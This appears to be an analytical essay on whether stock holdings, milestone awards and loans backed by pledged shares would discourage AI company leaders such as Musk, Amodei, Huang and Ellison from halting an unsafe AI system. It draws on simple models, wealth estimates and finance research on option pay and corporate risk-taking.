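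A direct effect on pay can also be small. Withdrawing an unsafe AI tool could immediately cause an executive to miss an adoption goal and lose $50,000. Meta's options do not mention AI, but an executive who expected hundreds of millions of dollars from them could lose all of it if a halt kept the share price below $1,116.

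## When a stake makes a halt look too expensive

An executive who would lose a fortune on her shares in a halt might lose the same fortune in a disaster. Whether the shares make her less willing to halt depends on how those two losses compare and on how much she cares about the harm a disaster would do to others. A small illustrative model makes the comparison explicit, using numbers that do not describe any real company.

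### Two leaders, one decision

A leader owns a share *a* of a company worth *V*. If the company carries on with an AI system, there is a probability *p* of a disaster that makes the company worthless and does harm *H*, measured in dollars, to other people. A halt removes that risk but costs the company a fraction *h* of its value. The leader gives the harm to others a weight *w*. If *w* is 1, a dollar of damage to strangers bothers her as much as losing a dollar of her own. If it is 0.01, it bothers her a hundredth as much. She halts if

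*a* × *h* × *V* < *a* × *p* × *V* + *w* × *p* × *H*

The left side is what the halt costs her. The right side is her own expected loss from a disaster plus the expected harm to others, as she weighs it.

Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion, a halt would cost 30% of that, and the chance of disaster is 5%. A leader with a 10% stake loses $30 billion by halting and avoids an expected loss of $5 billion. She will halt only if her concern for others outweighs the remaining $25 billion. For a leader with a 1% stake, the figure is $2.5 billion.

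Suppose the disaster would cost about as much as the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States, which *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) puts at an estimated $16 trillion. If both leaders have a *w* of 0.01, removing a 5% chance of that harm is worth $8 billion to each of them. The leader with a 1% stake halts and the leader with a 10% stake does not, although they know the same facts and care equally about other people. The leader with the 10% stake would halt only if she put the chance of disaster above 11.5%, while the leader with the 1% stake would halt at 1.8%.

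The size of a completely selfish leader's stake would not affect her decision. When *w* is zero, *a* and *V* appear on both sides and cancel, so she halts only if *h* is smaller than *p*. With a 30% cost and a 5% risk, she carries on whether she owns a tenth of the company or a thousandth. In this model, shares damage the judgement only of leaders who have some concern for others, because a larger stake means they lose more money by acting on it.

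The 5% is invented, but experts have given estimates at least that high for AI as a whole. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the estimated probability of a catastrophic outcome was above 5% for each of the 24 risks, even assuming that companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. Those estimates cover everyone's AI systems, though, so one company's halt would remove only part of the danger.

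### What a milestone award adds

Suppose the board also promises the leader $20 billion if the company reaches a milestone. She has a 50% chance of earning it if she carries on and there is no disaster, and no chance if she halts. The award therefore raises her expected cost of halting by 0.95 × 0.5 × $20 billion, or $9.5 billion.

| | 10% stake | 1% stake |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on her shares from a halt | $30 billion | $3 billion |
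| Expected loss on her shares if she carries on | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Gap that concern for others must fill | $25 billion | $2.5 billion |
| The same gap with the award | $34.5 billion | $12 billion |
| What preventing the harm is worth to her | $8 billion | $8 billion |

The award changes only the smaller owner's decision. She would have halted without it, while the larger owner would have continued either way. An award of a given size is therefore more likely to change the decision of a hired executive with few shares than that of a founder with many. Another $20 billion may also mean little to a founder who is already a billionaire, which would make the difference larger.

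An award can also change what a selfish leader does, because a halt takes 30% of the value of her shares but all of the award. If the chance of disaster were 35%, a leader who owned 10% of the company would halt without the award, because stopping would save her $5 billion on her shares. With the award, she would give up an expected $6.5 billion by stopping, so she would carry on.

A leader who expects to miss the milestone anyway has little to lose by halting. If her chance of reaching it is 2%, the award adds only about $0.4 billion to the cost of halting. If she is bound to receive a fixed $20 billion unless there is a disaster, halting makes her $1 billion better off on average, because it protects that money. The award discourages halting most when she will probably reach the milestone if she carries on and probably miss it if she stops.

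Near a threshold, even a modest halt can be expensive for the leader. If a short pause would cost the company 5% of its value, that matches the 5% risk of disaster, so on average she loses nothing on her shares by pausing. But if the pause makes her miss the milestone for good, she loses the same $9.5 billion as in a long halt. This is mostly a problem when a deadline is close. With years left, the pause might lower her chance of reaching the milestone from 50% to 48%, and the award would then give her no reason to refuse to pause.

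An executive who is far below a threshold may prefer a long shot to a safe improvement. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Holger Spamann give the example of a bank in a paper that Bebchuk (2009) attached to testimony before a committee of the US House of Representatives. The bank has $85 of assets and owes its depositors $90, so its shares are worth something only if its assets rise above $90. Its executives can add $5 for certain or take a 10% chance of adding $15. The certain $5 is worth more than three times as much on average, but the shares would still be worthless, so executives paid in shares prefer the gamble. Options can have this effect at a solvent bank too. In June 2009, Bank of America's share price had to roughly quadruple before the options it granted its executives in the years before the crisis would pay anything.

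The same reasoning would apply to an AI executive choosing between a slow, safe release that would miss her target and a hurried one that might reach it. But the bank example is also only arithmetic and does not show that real executives choose this way.

### Do owners have the most to lose?

Defenders of large stakes can reply that a long-term owner should be especially keen to prevent a disaster. A founder could lose nearly everything if the company failed, while a salaried executive would lose a job and a pension fund with a few shares in every large company would lose little. Bebchuk and Spamann concede that executives with much of their wealth in one bank may be more cautious than other shareholders, and that a failure would also hurt their careers.

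Lesser accidents also threaten the owner's wealth. Suppose carrying on brings a 20% chance of one that makes customers stop trusting the company and halves its value. The expected loss that the 10% owner avoids by halting rises from $5 billion to $15 billion, and her net loss from halting falls to $15 billion. If carrying on would cost the company more than 30% of its value on average, she would halt out of pure self-interest, and a large stake would help. At an average loss of 40%, the 10% owner gains $10 billion by halting and the 1% owner gains $1 billion, so the larger owner has more reason to put up with a fight with her investors over it.

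At the original 5% risk, though, fear of ruin alone would rarely be enough to make a leader halt. Economists often assume that each doubling of wealth brings the same increase in satisfaction. If that were true of a leader who had all her wealth in the company and no concern for others, she would accept a guaranteed 30% loss from halting only if the disaster would leave her with less than a thousandth of her wealth.

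The argument about trust also depends on who gets hurt. Economists writing on the economic policy research site VoxEU found that when regulators fined firms for harming their own customers or investors, the firms' market value fell by nine times the fine on average, but share prices did not react when the victims did not trade with the firm. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, similarly found that polluters lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, with no sign of a further loss from damaged reputation. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reached the same conclusion with newer data. So an owner has good reason to fear an AI product that cheats its users, but less reason to fear one that helps somebody attack strangers. An AI accident that killed thousands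 of people would probably frighten customers and lawmakers whoever the victims were, but none of these studies covers anything on that scale.

The main weakness in the owners' case is that shareholders bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe. The 10% owner can lose no more than the $100 billion her shares are worth, so she loses the same amount whether the disaster does $1 trillion or $16 trillion of harm to others. Friedman calls this the judgment-proof problem. No AI company could pay for a large enough catastrophe, so its liability effectively stops at what it can pay, and the victims bear the rest.

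Bebchuk and Spamann had made the same point about banks. Their example is a bank with $90 of deposits and $10 of shareholders' capital. Strategy A has a 90% chance of gaining $2 and a 10% chance of losing $10. Strategy B has a 90% chance of gaining $3 and a 10% chance of losing $50. On average, A gains 80 cents and B loses $2.30. But the shareholders cannot lose more than their $10, so B is worth $1.70 to them and A only 80 cents. Depositors, or the government that insures them, would bear the other $40 of B's loss. An executive who holds the bank's shares has the same reason to choose B.

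The published version of *Regulating Bankers' Pay* (Bebchuk and Spamann, 2010) concludes that aligning executives' interests more closely with shareholders' cannot prevent risks that benefit shareholders but do greater harm to society. Making executives wait longer for their shares does not solve this. In *Reducing Incentives for Risk-Taking*, Bebchuk and Spamann (2009) write that the problem would remain even if executives' interests exactly matched those of long-term shareholders. If that is right, Tesla's vesting dates in the 2030s may discourage Musk from chasing a brief rise in the share price, but they give him no extra reason to consider harm that Tesla would never pay for.

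Banks borrow far more than most technology companies, so their shareholders can pass even fairly small losses on to others. At an AI company with little debt, shareholders would pay for an ordinary accident themselves, provided the courts held the company liable. The owners' case is therefore reasonable for accidents the company can afford but poor for catastrophes it cannot. A disaster that threatened everybody would be an exception, because the danger to the leader and her family would give her a reason to halt however many shares she had.

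Before the financial crisis, owning shares in their banks did not stop chief executives from taking risks that could hurt them. *Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis* (Stulz, 2009) reports that the median bank chief executive held shares and options worth $36 million at the end of 2006. Most did not sell before the crash and lost heavily, and there is some evidence that banks whose chiefs had more at stake did worse. Stulz thinks the executives did not see the losses coming. Bebchuk and Spamann reply that losing a fortune does not prove the bet was irrational. If a roulette wheel paid four times the stake on black, someone might sensibly play and still lose everything.

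### If rivals carry on

This section has so far assumed that a halt removes all the risk, but some would remain if other companies kept building similar systems. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses made-up figures for two countries, in which the risk of catastrophe is 40% if both race, 20% if one does and 10% if neither does. If both are racing and one stops, the risk is halved but not eliminated.

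If a lone halt likewise cut the risk in the model from 5% to 2.5%, preventing that harm would be worth $4 billion to each leader instead of $8 billion. The 1% owner, without the award, would still stop, because stopping would cost her about $2.7 billion. If a lone halt removed only a quarter of the risk, it would be worth $2 billion to her and cost about $2.8 billion, so she would carry on too. The cost could also be higher, because customers might move to a rival. A leader who owned part of that rival would get some of the money back.

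In the extreme case, a rival is certain to release the dangerous system anyway. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players racing to be first. Both suffer the same disaster whichever of them causes it, so the prospect of disaster, however terrible, gives neither a reason to wait. A leader who believes her own system is safer than the rival's has a reason to hurry, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The premium grows with the severity of the disaster, so concern for others becomes a reason to carry on.

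Musk has described a similar change of mind. In remarks Friedman quotes, he said he had moved slowly on AI and humanoid robots for fear of making *Terminator* real, until he realised it would happen with or without him. A leader who believes that would carry on even without a stock award. But Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the runner-up gets almost nothing. The cancellation does not hold if one company's halt might persuade the other to stop.

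If all the companies halt together, none of them loses customers to a rival, and the halt might cost 10% of the company's value instead of 30%. The 10% owner would then lose $10 billion and avoid an expected loss of $5 billion. Her concern for others, worth $8 billion, more than covers the $5 billion difference, so she would support an industry-wide halt even though she refuses to halt alone.

Companies might hold back together without a government, but only under some conditions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that care only about profit. They always race if the risk of disaster is low enough. At a moderate risk, they may race or hold back together, depending on what each expects of the other. In one example at that level, a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced, but that loss is enough to make it race.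 According to the paper, restraint would be easier if the firms also counted harm to society. It would be harder if they could hide their progress from each other.

A milestone award could turn the 10% owner against a joint halt as well. If she still lost the award under a joint halt, she would lose another $9.5 billion. The gap would rise from $5 billion to $14.5 billion, which is more than the $8 billion she would give up out of concern for others.

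## What an AI slowdown would cost leaders personally

The two leaders in the model held hypothetical stakes. Company filings and wealth estimates from Forbes and Bloomberg allow a rough calculation of what a slowdown would cost real leaders.

### Estimating exposure

The calculation multiplies the number of shares a leader already owns by the share price and an assumed percentage fall to get the loss on paper. It then adds the drop in value of awards the leader has not yet earned, and subtracts money the leader would have given to charity or paid in tax.

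personal loss = (shares × price × fall + drop in expected value of unearned awards) × (1 − fraction promised to charity) × (1 − tax rate)

Dario Amodei, for example, had 240,637,980 Anthropic shares, including a few million options and stock units, according to the company's October 2026 filing before its public offering, as reported in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. If he sold none in the offering, they were worth $21.1 billion at the November 23 closing price of $87.64. A 30% fall in the share price would cost him $6.3 billion. But he has promised 80% of his stake to charity, so his own loss would be $1.3 billion. If he had planned to sell the rest, federal tax would have taken up to 23.8% of the gain, so his after-tax loss could be as low as about $1 billion.

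The figures below leave out tax, the least certain deduction, because many founders never sell and American heirs owe no income tax on gains from before the owner's death. The figures use the model's assumption of a 30% fall, which is not a forecast. A 15% fall would halve every figure.

Losses on unearned awards are harder to estimate. Tesla's shares would have to rise 31% from their October price before Musk earned any tranche, so a fall would make the tranches less likely without taking away anything he already has. The first four tranches would be worth $78 billion at a market value of $3.5 trillion. If the fall cut his own estimate of his chance of earning them from 40% to 20%, his expected loss would be $15.6 billion. Tesla's accountants valued the whole award at $132.3 billion when the share price was higher. If a 30% fall halved that value, he would lose about $66 billion.

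### Five leaders

All the dates in this table are in 2026.

| Leader | Main shares | Estimated wealth | Loss from a 30% fall | Share of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | SpaceX, Tesla | $890 billion (December 1) | $267 billion | 30% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | $218 billion (December 1) | $65 billion | 30% |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | $133 billion (December 1) | $40 billion | 30% |
| Larry Ellison | Oracle | $139 billion (November 20) | $35 billion | 25% |
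| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | $21 billion (November 23) | $6.3 billion | 30% |

The first three wealth figures are Forbes estimates, from InternetUA's *Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026). Bloomberg's figure for Musk at the end of November was almost the same, $891 billion, according to International Business Times' *10 Richest Men In The World* (2026). For these three leaders, the table treats the whole fortune as shares in their own companies, so the losses are upper limits. Amodei's 30% is also an upper limit, because the table includes none of his other wealth.

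Ellison's row includes only his Oracle shares, about 1.16 billion of them at $102 each. He also owns shares in Tesla and SpaceX, so a fall across all AI companies would cost him more than $35 billion.

Musk's loss on what he already owns would be 4 to 17 times the two guesses for his 2025 award, so the award adds roughly 6% to 25% to his exposure. That is a lot of money, but he would face an enormous loss even without the award.

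Some of these leaders could not easily sell their shares before announcing a halt, even if insider-trading law allowed it. Anthropic's founders must keep most of theirs for up to a year after the November offering. Musk must hold his SpaceX shares longer than the 180 days required of the company's other top investors, according to the Associated Press' *A look at the SpaceX IPO by the numbers* (2026).

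### Anthropic's founders and their promise to give

Anthropic's seven co-founders each hold about 232 million to 244 million shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company. Their special voting share has no economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so it doesn't add to their financial exposure.

Each founder has promised to give away 80% of their stake. Amodei has already put 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts, and the count above excludes those shares. But the promise is not binding. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that the filing describes it as a "voluntary, revocable" statement of intent, with no timetable. A founder who lost most of their fortune could decide to keep the rest.

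If all seven keep their promises, a 30% fall from the November 23 price would cost them a combined $8.9 billion and their charities $35.5 billion. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which holds another 846.8 million shares, would lose $22 billion.

Promising to give away four-fifths of a fortune may not make a halt easier. A founder who mainly wants money to spend has only a fifth as much at stake after making the promise. But a founder who made it because the money could save many lives may count the charities' loss in full, and would then have as much reason to avoid a halt as before, even though the charities would bear most of the loss. Such a founder would also give more weight to the people a dangerous system might hurt, so a promised fortune is still more reassuring than an ordinary one of the same size.

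The fund has something like a market-value milestone. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to it for every 50% rise in value above a baseline. Canelakes relays a report that the baseline is the $83 offering price, which would put the next step near $124.50 a share. At that price, 2% of the company is worth about $45 billion. A halt that kept the shares below $124.50 would delay that gift, and the people who decide whether to halt include those who most want to give it.

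### One company, the whole industry, or the market

A 30% fall could come from a halt at one company, a halt across the industry, or a general drop in what investors will pay for AI shares. The same leader could lose a lot in one case and very little in another.

If Anthropic alone withdrew its best models, its customers could switch to OpenAI or Google. Amodei would lose money, but Huang might not, because Anthropic's rivals would need chips to serve the new customers. If every developer stopped training larger models, Anthropic would keep its customers, but Nvidia and Oracle would lose orders. So Amodei would lose more from halting alone, while Huang and Ellison would lose more from a joint halt. Huang and Ellison cannot order other companies to halt, but they can lobby against a joint halt. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not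 slow frontier development on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the industry. That position also suits its founders' finances, although competition alone would explain it.

Zuckerberg's case is less clear. Meta earns its money from advertising and spends heavily on AI, so a pause might raise its profits for a while. In February 2023, its shares rose 23% in a day after it cut its spending plans and announced a large share buyback. Investors tired of the AI spending might react similarly to a pause, while others might conclude that Meta had lost the AI race.

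A general fall in AI shares can happen without anyone halting development. Shortly before Anthropic's offering, Wall Street estimates valued the company at about $2 trillion, which would have put Amodei's stake at $28.4 billion. AI shares then fell, and Anthropic set a price range that valued it at no more than $1.4 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*). At the final price of $83 a share, his stake was worth $20 billion, about 30% less than the earlier estimates implied, even though no one had stopped training models.

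A leader deciding whether to halt should ignore losses that would happen anyway. The leader also has less left to lose after a general fall in share prices. When Oracle's shares peaked at $345 in September 2025, a 30% fall would have cost Ellison $120 billion on the shares he holds now. At $102, the same percentage fall would cost him $35 billion.

### What past shocks can tell

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on January 27, 2025, as investors reacted to a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The fall removed about $590 billion of Nvidia's value and around $20 billion of Huang's wealth, though the shares recovered more than 40% of the loss the next day. Investors feared that developers would need fewer chips, and a halt to training would raise the same fear. The episode is therefore a fair guide to how a halt would affect Nvidia's shares, but a poor guide for AI developers,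 because the news was that AI could progress more cheaply, which is nearly the opposite of a halt. Meta's shares, for example, rose that day.

The larger shock came in November 2026, when Huang resigned. AFP's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026) put the company's loss in market value that week at about $800 billion. The board brought him back on November 23, and the shares rose 31% in a day, to $164.50. They were still down 25% over the month, and Huang had lost $44 billion, slightly more than the loss in the table.

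The fall in Nvidia's shares after Jensen Huang resigned is also an imperfect guide to what an AI slowdown would cost leaders. ABC News' *Nvidia stock tumbles after CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026) attributes his resignation to reports about his private life, and Nvidia could make and sell the same chips without him. The main American share indexes rose in the week he left, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026), so investors seem to have treated his departure at first as one company's problem.

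Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia's CEO also moved the share prices of many other companies. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, and Dell, which makes AI servers, each gained more than 20%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Surges 31% as Jensen Huang Returns as CEO on November 23* (2026). Anthropic's shares fell 1.4% on the same day. Shares of AI suppliers and developers can evidently move in opposite directions, so a single percentage for "AI shares" may mislead.

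Oracle's shares lost about 70% between September 2025 and November 2026, and Ellison's wealth fell from $393 billion to $139 billion. The cause this time was investors' worry about the company's debt and its huge spending on AI data centres, according to Burleigh (2026), in *Oracle's Larry Ellison has fallen from the top 10 richest billionaires*. Oracle was building as fast as it could during the slide, so carrying on can also be very costly, and a leader in Ellison's position might gain from building more slowly. Slowing down would not help much if the whole industry stopped, because Oracle has borrowed to build computing capacity that its customers would then no longer need.

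Unlike these shocks, Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was a halt, though the government ordered it. Investors had paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share in a funding round that May and June, and new investors paid $83, or 41% more, in November. So 19 days without its two best models did no lasting damage visible in the share price. The company's growth did slow in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz blames that largely on models that users disliked and on stronger competition.

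That is some evidence against the first premise, that a halt would cost a leader a great deal. The evidence is limited because Anthropic kept selling its other models and investors were paying more for AI companies generally. Anthropic was also still private in June, so it had no daily share price that would have shown a temporary fall. A year-long halt while rivals kept training would probably turn out very differently.

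### How a margin call works

Many wealthy founders borrow against their shares instead of selling them. This gives them cash without tax on a sale, and they keep their voting rights. The shares they put up as security are called pledged shares, and the loan-to-value ratio is the loan divided by the value of those shares. If the share price falls and the ratio rises above a limit in the contract, the lender makes a margin call, demanding repayment or more security.

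Suppose a founder owns 10 million shares at $100 each and pledges all of them for a $400 million loan. The loan is 40% of the shares' value, and her contract sets the limit at 60%. The company then halts an AI system and the shares drop to $60. The loan is now 67% of their $600 million value, so the lender tells her to bring it back to 40%. She has no cash or other assets, so she must sell 4.44 million shares and use the $267 million to repay part of the loan.

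| | Before | After the fall | After the forced sale | If the price recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share price | $100 | $60 | $60 | $100 |
| Shares owned | 10 million | 10 million | 5.56 million | 5.56 million |
| Loan | $400 million | $400 million | $133 million | $133 million |
| Loan-to-value ratio | 40% | 67% | 40% | 24% |
| Left after repaying the loan | $600 million | $200 million | $200 million | $422 million |

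A year later the company shows that the system is safe, and the shares return to $100. A founder without a loan would be back where she started. The borrower is $178 million worse off, because she sold when the price was lowest. She may also owe about $63 million in federal tax on the sale, and she has lost 44% of the votes attached to her shares.

If the shares had fallen only 30%, to $70, the ratio would have been 57% and the lender could not have demanded anything. Like a market-value milestone, the limit makes a small difference in the share price very expensive for the leader. A borrower can avoid this by borrowing less or keeping shares in reserve.

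### Ellison, Musk and Son

Ellison has pledged the most of the three. In September 2026 he pledged another 67 million Oracle shares as security for personal loans, according to the German report *Verpfändung* (2026). That brought the total to 413 million, or 35.7% of his holding (CFi.CN, *埃里森质押Oracle股票 AI债务风险引爆市场*, 2026). Earlier that month he had cancelled a sale of up to 50 million shares, which would have raised roughly $7.5 billion (Business Standard, *Larry Ellison cancels plan to sell Oracle stock*, 2026). The sale would have reduced his exposure to Oracle's share price.

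Oracle's board says the pledged shares do not secure margin loans and that Ellison can repay what he owes without selling any of them. A fall in the share price may therefore not automatically trigger a margin call, although lenders can write similar terms into other loans. Ellison also has about 744 million unpledged Oracle shares.

His pledged Oracle shares were worth about $61 billion in September, at $148 a share. Even if his lenders insisted on keeping that much security, which is stricter than they are likely to be, he could meet the demand by pledging more shares until the price dropped to about $53, roughly half its level in late November. If a halt took 30% off Oracle's share price, he would still have unpledged shares left.

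Ellison's reserve is weaker than it looks because it consists of the same shares. Prices in the credit market implied a 29% chance that Oracle would default on its debts within five years, CFi.CN reported. *Larry Ellison Borrowed Against His Tesla and SpaceX Stock* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that he has also pledged shares in those two companies for loans connected to his son's purchase of Warner Bros. Those shares might hold their value if Oracle alone were in trouble, but an industry-wide halt could reduce the value of all three holdings.

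Musk's position at Tesla is much safer. Tesla's 2024 proxy statement listed about 238 million of his shares as security for personal debts. The company's pledging policy limits what he can borrow against them to $3.5 billion or a quarter of their value, whichever is lower. At the October price, the pledged shares are worth $92 billion, so the maximum loan is under 4% of their value. The share price would have to fall about 85%, to $59, before a $3.5 billion loan exceeded a quarter of their value.

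Musk's 2025 Tesla award allows only limited pledging of its shares as loan collateral, and he has not earned any of them yet. A lender would lend little against shares that he might never receive. Tesla's pledging policy does not cover his SpaceX shares, so he could still have large loans against those.

In April 2022, Musk arranged a $12.5 billion loan against Tesla shares to help buy Twitter. The loan would have started at 20% of the shares' value, and a 43% fall in the share price would have raised it to 35%, triggering a margin call. He dropped the loan a month later and found other funding. Tesla's shares then fell by more than 43% before the end of the year.

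Masayoshi Son runs the Japanese investment company SoftBank, one of the largest backers of OpenAI. He has borrowed against his SoftBank shares for years, and according to press reports in 2019, he had pledged more than a third of his stake. In March 2020, after SoftBank's shares had plunged, the company announced up to 2 trillion yen of share buybacks. That helped the share price, which protected Son's loans. The investment fund Elliott had already been pressing for a buyback, so the loans may not have influenced the decision.

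### Research on pledged shares

The best-known study is *Shareholder Wealth Consequences of Insider Pledging of Company Stock as Collateral for Personal Loans* (2019), by Dou, Masulis and Zein. It examines companies in Taiwan, where pledging is common and must be disclosed. In 2011 Taiwan changed its law so that directors who pledged more than half of their shares lost the votes on the excess. This gave directors a reason to pledge less that was unrelated to their companies' performance. The change therefore provides better evidence than a simple comparison of companies with and without pledged shares, because insiders who borrow may differ from other insiders in many ways.

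Dou and colleagues found that shareholders gained when pledging fell. They also found that margin calls made crashes worse at companies with pledged shares, and that these companies took fewer business risks. They attribute this caution to the risk that insiders could lose their shares or their control in a crash.

Chan, Chen, Hu and Liu also studied Taiwan in *Share Pledges and Margin Call Pressure* (2018) and found that companies whose controlling shareholders had pledged shares were more likely to start buying back stock when a margin call threatened. In *Stock pledge, risk of losing control and corporate innovation* (2020), Pang and Wang found less innovation at Chinese companies whose largest shareholder had pledged shares.

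The buyback result is the most relevant to a halt, because it suggests that leaders with loans use company decisions to hold up the share price, which a halt would usually lower. The caution that Dou and colleagues found is harder to apply. A cautious borrower might refuse to release a risky AI system because an accident could make the shares plunge, but might also refuse to withdraw a system already on sale because that would lower the price at once. None of these studies looked at safety decisions, and most of the companies were far smaller than Oracle or Tesla.

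### Does a loan make a halt less likely?

A loan against shares can give a leader a reason to avoid a halt that the shares alone would not. If the halt lowers the share price, the leader may be forced to sell, which makes the loss permanent even if the price later recovers. This matters most for a short precautionary halt, which a leader with no debt could most easily wait out.

The lender also shares the loss from a disaster. In the example, the founder has $600 million after her debt. If a disaster made her shares worthless, she would lose that $600 million and the lender would lose the other $400 million, because she has nothing else to repay it with. A founder with no loan would lose the whole $1 billion. If a halt would permanently take 40% off the share price, either founder would lose $400 million by halting. A completely selfish founder with no loan would therefore halt when the chance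 of disaster is above 40%, while an equally selfish borrower would halt only when it is above 67%.

Both effects depend on a leader having large loans and few other assets. Musk's borrowing under Tesla's policy is too small for either effect to matter. Ellison still has his unpledged Oracle shares, and his lenders could pursue his other property, so he would bear more of the losses from a disaster than the founder in the example.

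A disaster would also trigger a margin call, probably a worse one than a halt would. A leader who had borrowed against their shares and thought a disaster likely would therefore have an extra reason to halt early, while the shares still covered the loan. But a halt would lower the share price now, and the disaster might never happen, so a leader close to the loan's limit would be tempted to wait.

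## Evidence from other industries on stock pay, risk and safety

A leader with billions at stake might still order a halt, so the argument needs its second premise, that the prospect of such losses changes what leaders decide. The best-known evidence comes from ordinary executives in other industries, and much of it concerns stock options.

### Why options should encourage risk more than shares

An executive whose company's shares trade at $100 must choose between two plans. The careful plan will raise the price to $110. The bold plan is equally likely to take it to $150 or $50, an average of $100. The careful plan is better for her if she owns shares. But if she has options to buy shares at $100, she gains $10 per option from the careful plan and an average of $25 from the bold one, because she gains $50 if the bold plan succeeds and loses nothing if it fails.

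Options can also make people cautious. When the share price is $200, an option to buy at $100 is worth $100, and a 10% fall in the share price cuts the option's value by a fifth. An executive with most of her savings in such options may want to avoid large swings. Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, describe both effects and conclude that theory alone cannot show which is stronger.

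The incentives that options give an executive probably depend on how far the share price is above the exercise price. Stulz and Rüdiger Fahlenbrach point out that options already well in profit give much the same incentives as shares. Musk's 2018 options are so far in profit that they behave almost exactly like shares. His 2025 award, which would pay him nothing at Tesla's October 2026 share price, behaves much more like a new option.

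Shue and Townsend also say that shares that vest only above a performance threshold are similar to options. By 2008, nearly 40% of equity awards had performance conditions. Research on options therefore applies more directly to milestone awards than to the shares that founders already own.

### Option grants that rise on schedule

Companies that grant more options usually have more volatile share prices, but this does not prove that options cause risk-taking. A company with many risky projects available may grant options to persuade a cautious chief executive to pursue those projects. The projects would then explain both the options and the volatility.

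An American accounting change in 2005 made companies grant fewer options, but it is hard to use as a test of how options affect risk-taking. It affected every company at once, and many of the companies that cut options gave their executives more shares instead, often with performance conditions. Shue and Townsend looked for increases in option pay that came at different times in different companies, for reasons unrelated to risk. They studied chief executives of companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, from 1992 to 2010.

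Shue and Townsend's first method tests whether share prices became more volatile in years when executives were due for larger option grants. It relies on boards that fix the dollar value of an executive's yearly options for a few years and then raise it. If an executive's cycles began in 1990 and 1992, the next should begin in 1994. Shue and Townsend used the predicted year even when the actual increase came earlier or later, because an executive might have negotiated a different date for reasons connected with risk. In the predicted years, the value of option grants rose about 15% more than in other years.

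The second method compares executives who get a fixed value of options each year with executives who get a fixed number. Two executives might each start with 28,128 options worth $1 million. If an industry-wide rise in share prices lifts the company's shares by 20%, the executive with the fixed number gets options worth $1.2 million the next year, while the other still gets $1 million. Neither executive caused the industry's rise, so the difference in their pay is largely luck.

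Both methods gave similar results. A 10% larger option grant raised share-price volatility by 2.8% to 4.2%. At a typical company, this would take yearly volatility from 29% to about 30%. The effect seemed larger in finance and high technology, though the evidence for that is only suggestive.

The study's main weakness as evidence about halting is that most of the extra risk came from borrowing. Debt makes a company's share price more volatile without changing its products, and the effect on investment was small and generally not statistically significant. The study therefore provides good evidence that options change what executives do, but no direct evidence that options make products less safe.

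### When a workplace chemical turns out to cause cancer

Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn (2013), in *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk*, studied what executives do when they suddenly learn of a danger. The US government occasionally adds chemicals to its official list of substances that cause cancer. A company whose workers have already handled a newly listed chemical then faces possible lawsuits and stricter regulation. A typical claim might cost the company 5% of its assets.

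Gormley and colleagues identified 143 companies in industries where at least 5% of workers had been exposed to a chemical that the government listed between 1985 and 2004. They compared these with 341 companies in similar industries without such exposure. The variance of the affected companies' share returns, a measure of how much the returns fluctuate, rose by about 60% after the listings.

The average company responded by borrowing less and buying unrelated, cash-rich businesses. But chief executives whose existing pay rewarded volatility, as options do, reduced risk less. They made smaller cuts to debt and to research and development, saved less cash, and made fewer of these acquisitions. When an executive's pay was one standard deviation more option-like, the variance of the company's share returns rose 50% more.

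The executives already had their options when the news arrived, so the news could not have been the reason for granting them. But the boards had not granted options at random. Executives with many options might have been bolder, or might have run companies that would have reacted differently anyway. Gormley and colleagues obtained similar results after allowing for age, time in the job and the company's financial weakness, which makes these explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out. The researchers also knew only which industries had used the chemicals, not which companies.

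*CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe* cites a related finding by Low (2009) that chief executives whose pay gave them little reason to take risks made their companies financially safer when those companies gained more protection from takeovers.

The cancer study is a closer parallel to an AI halt than the study of option grants, because it concerns leaders deciding whether to retreat after bad news about safety. The smaller cuts to research are especially relevant, since an AI halt could mean stopping research. But the retreat mostly protected the company and its chief executive. Buying an unrelated business does not help workers who have inhaled a carcinogen, and the main results concern finance and investment, not whether companies stopped using the chemicals.

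Boards responded to the news by making new pay less sensitive to the share price and to volatility. Old awards changed more slowly, and three years later they still made up almost half of the average affected executive's financial incentive to take risks. An AI company's board might have the same trouble if it discovered a danger after granting a ten-year award. Tesla's board could not rewrite the milestones without Musk's signature.

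### Option pay and product recalls

Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak of the University of Notre Dame studied product safety directly. Their sample, which Gilroy (2015) describes in *Throwing caution to the wind*, included 386 chief executives at companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration between 2004 and 2011. These companies made food, personal care products, drugs and medical devices. The researchers measured how much of each executive's pay came from options over two years, then counted product recalls in the following year.

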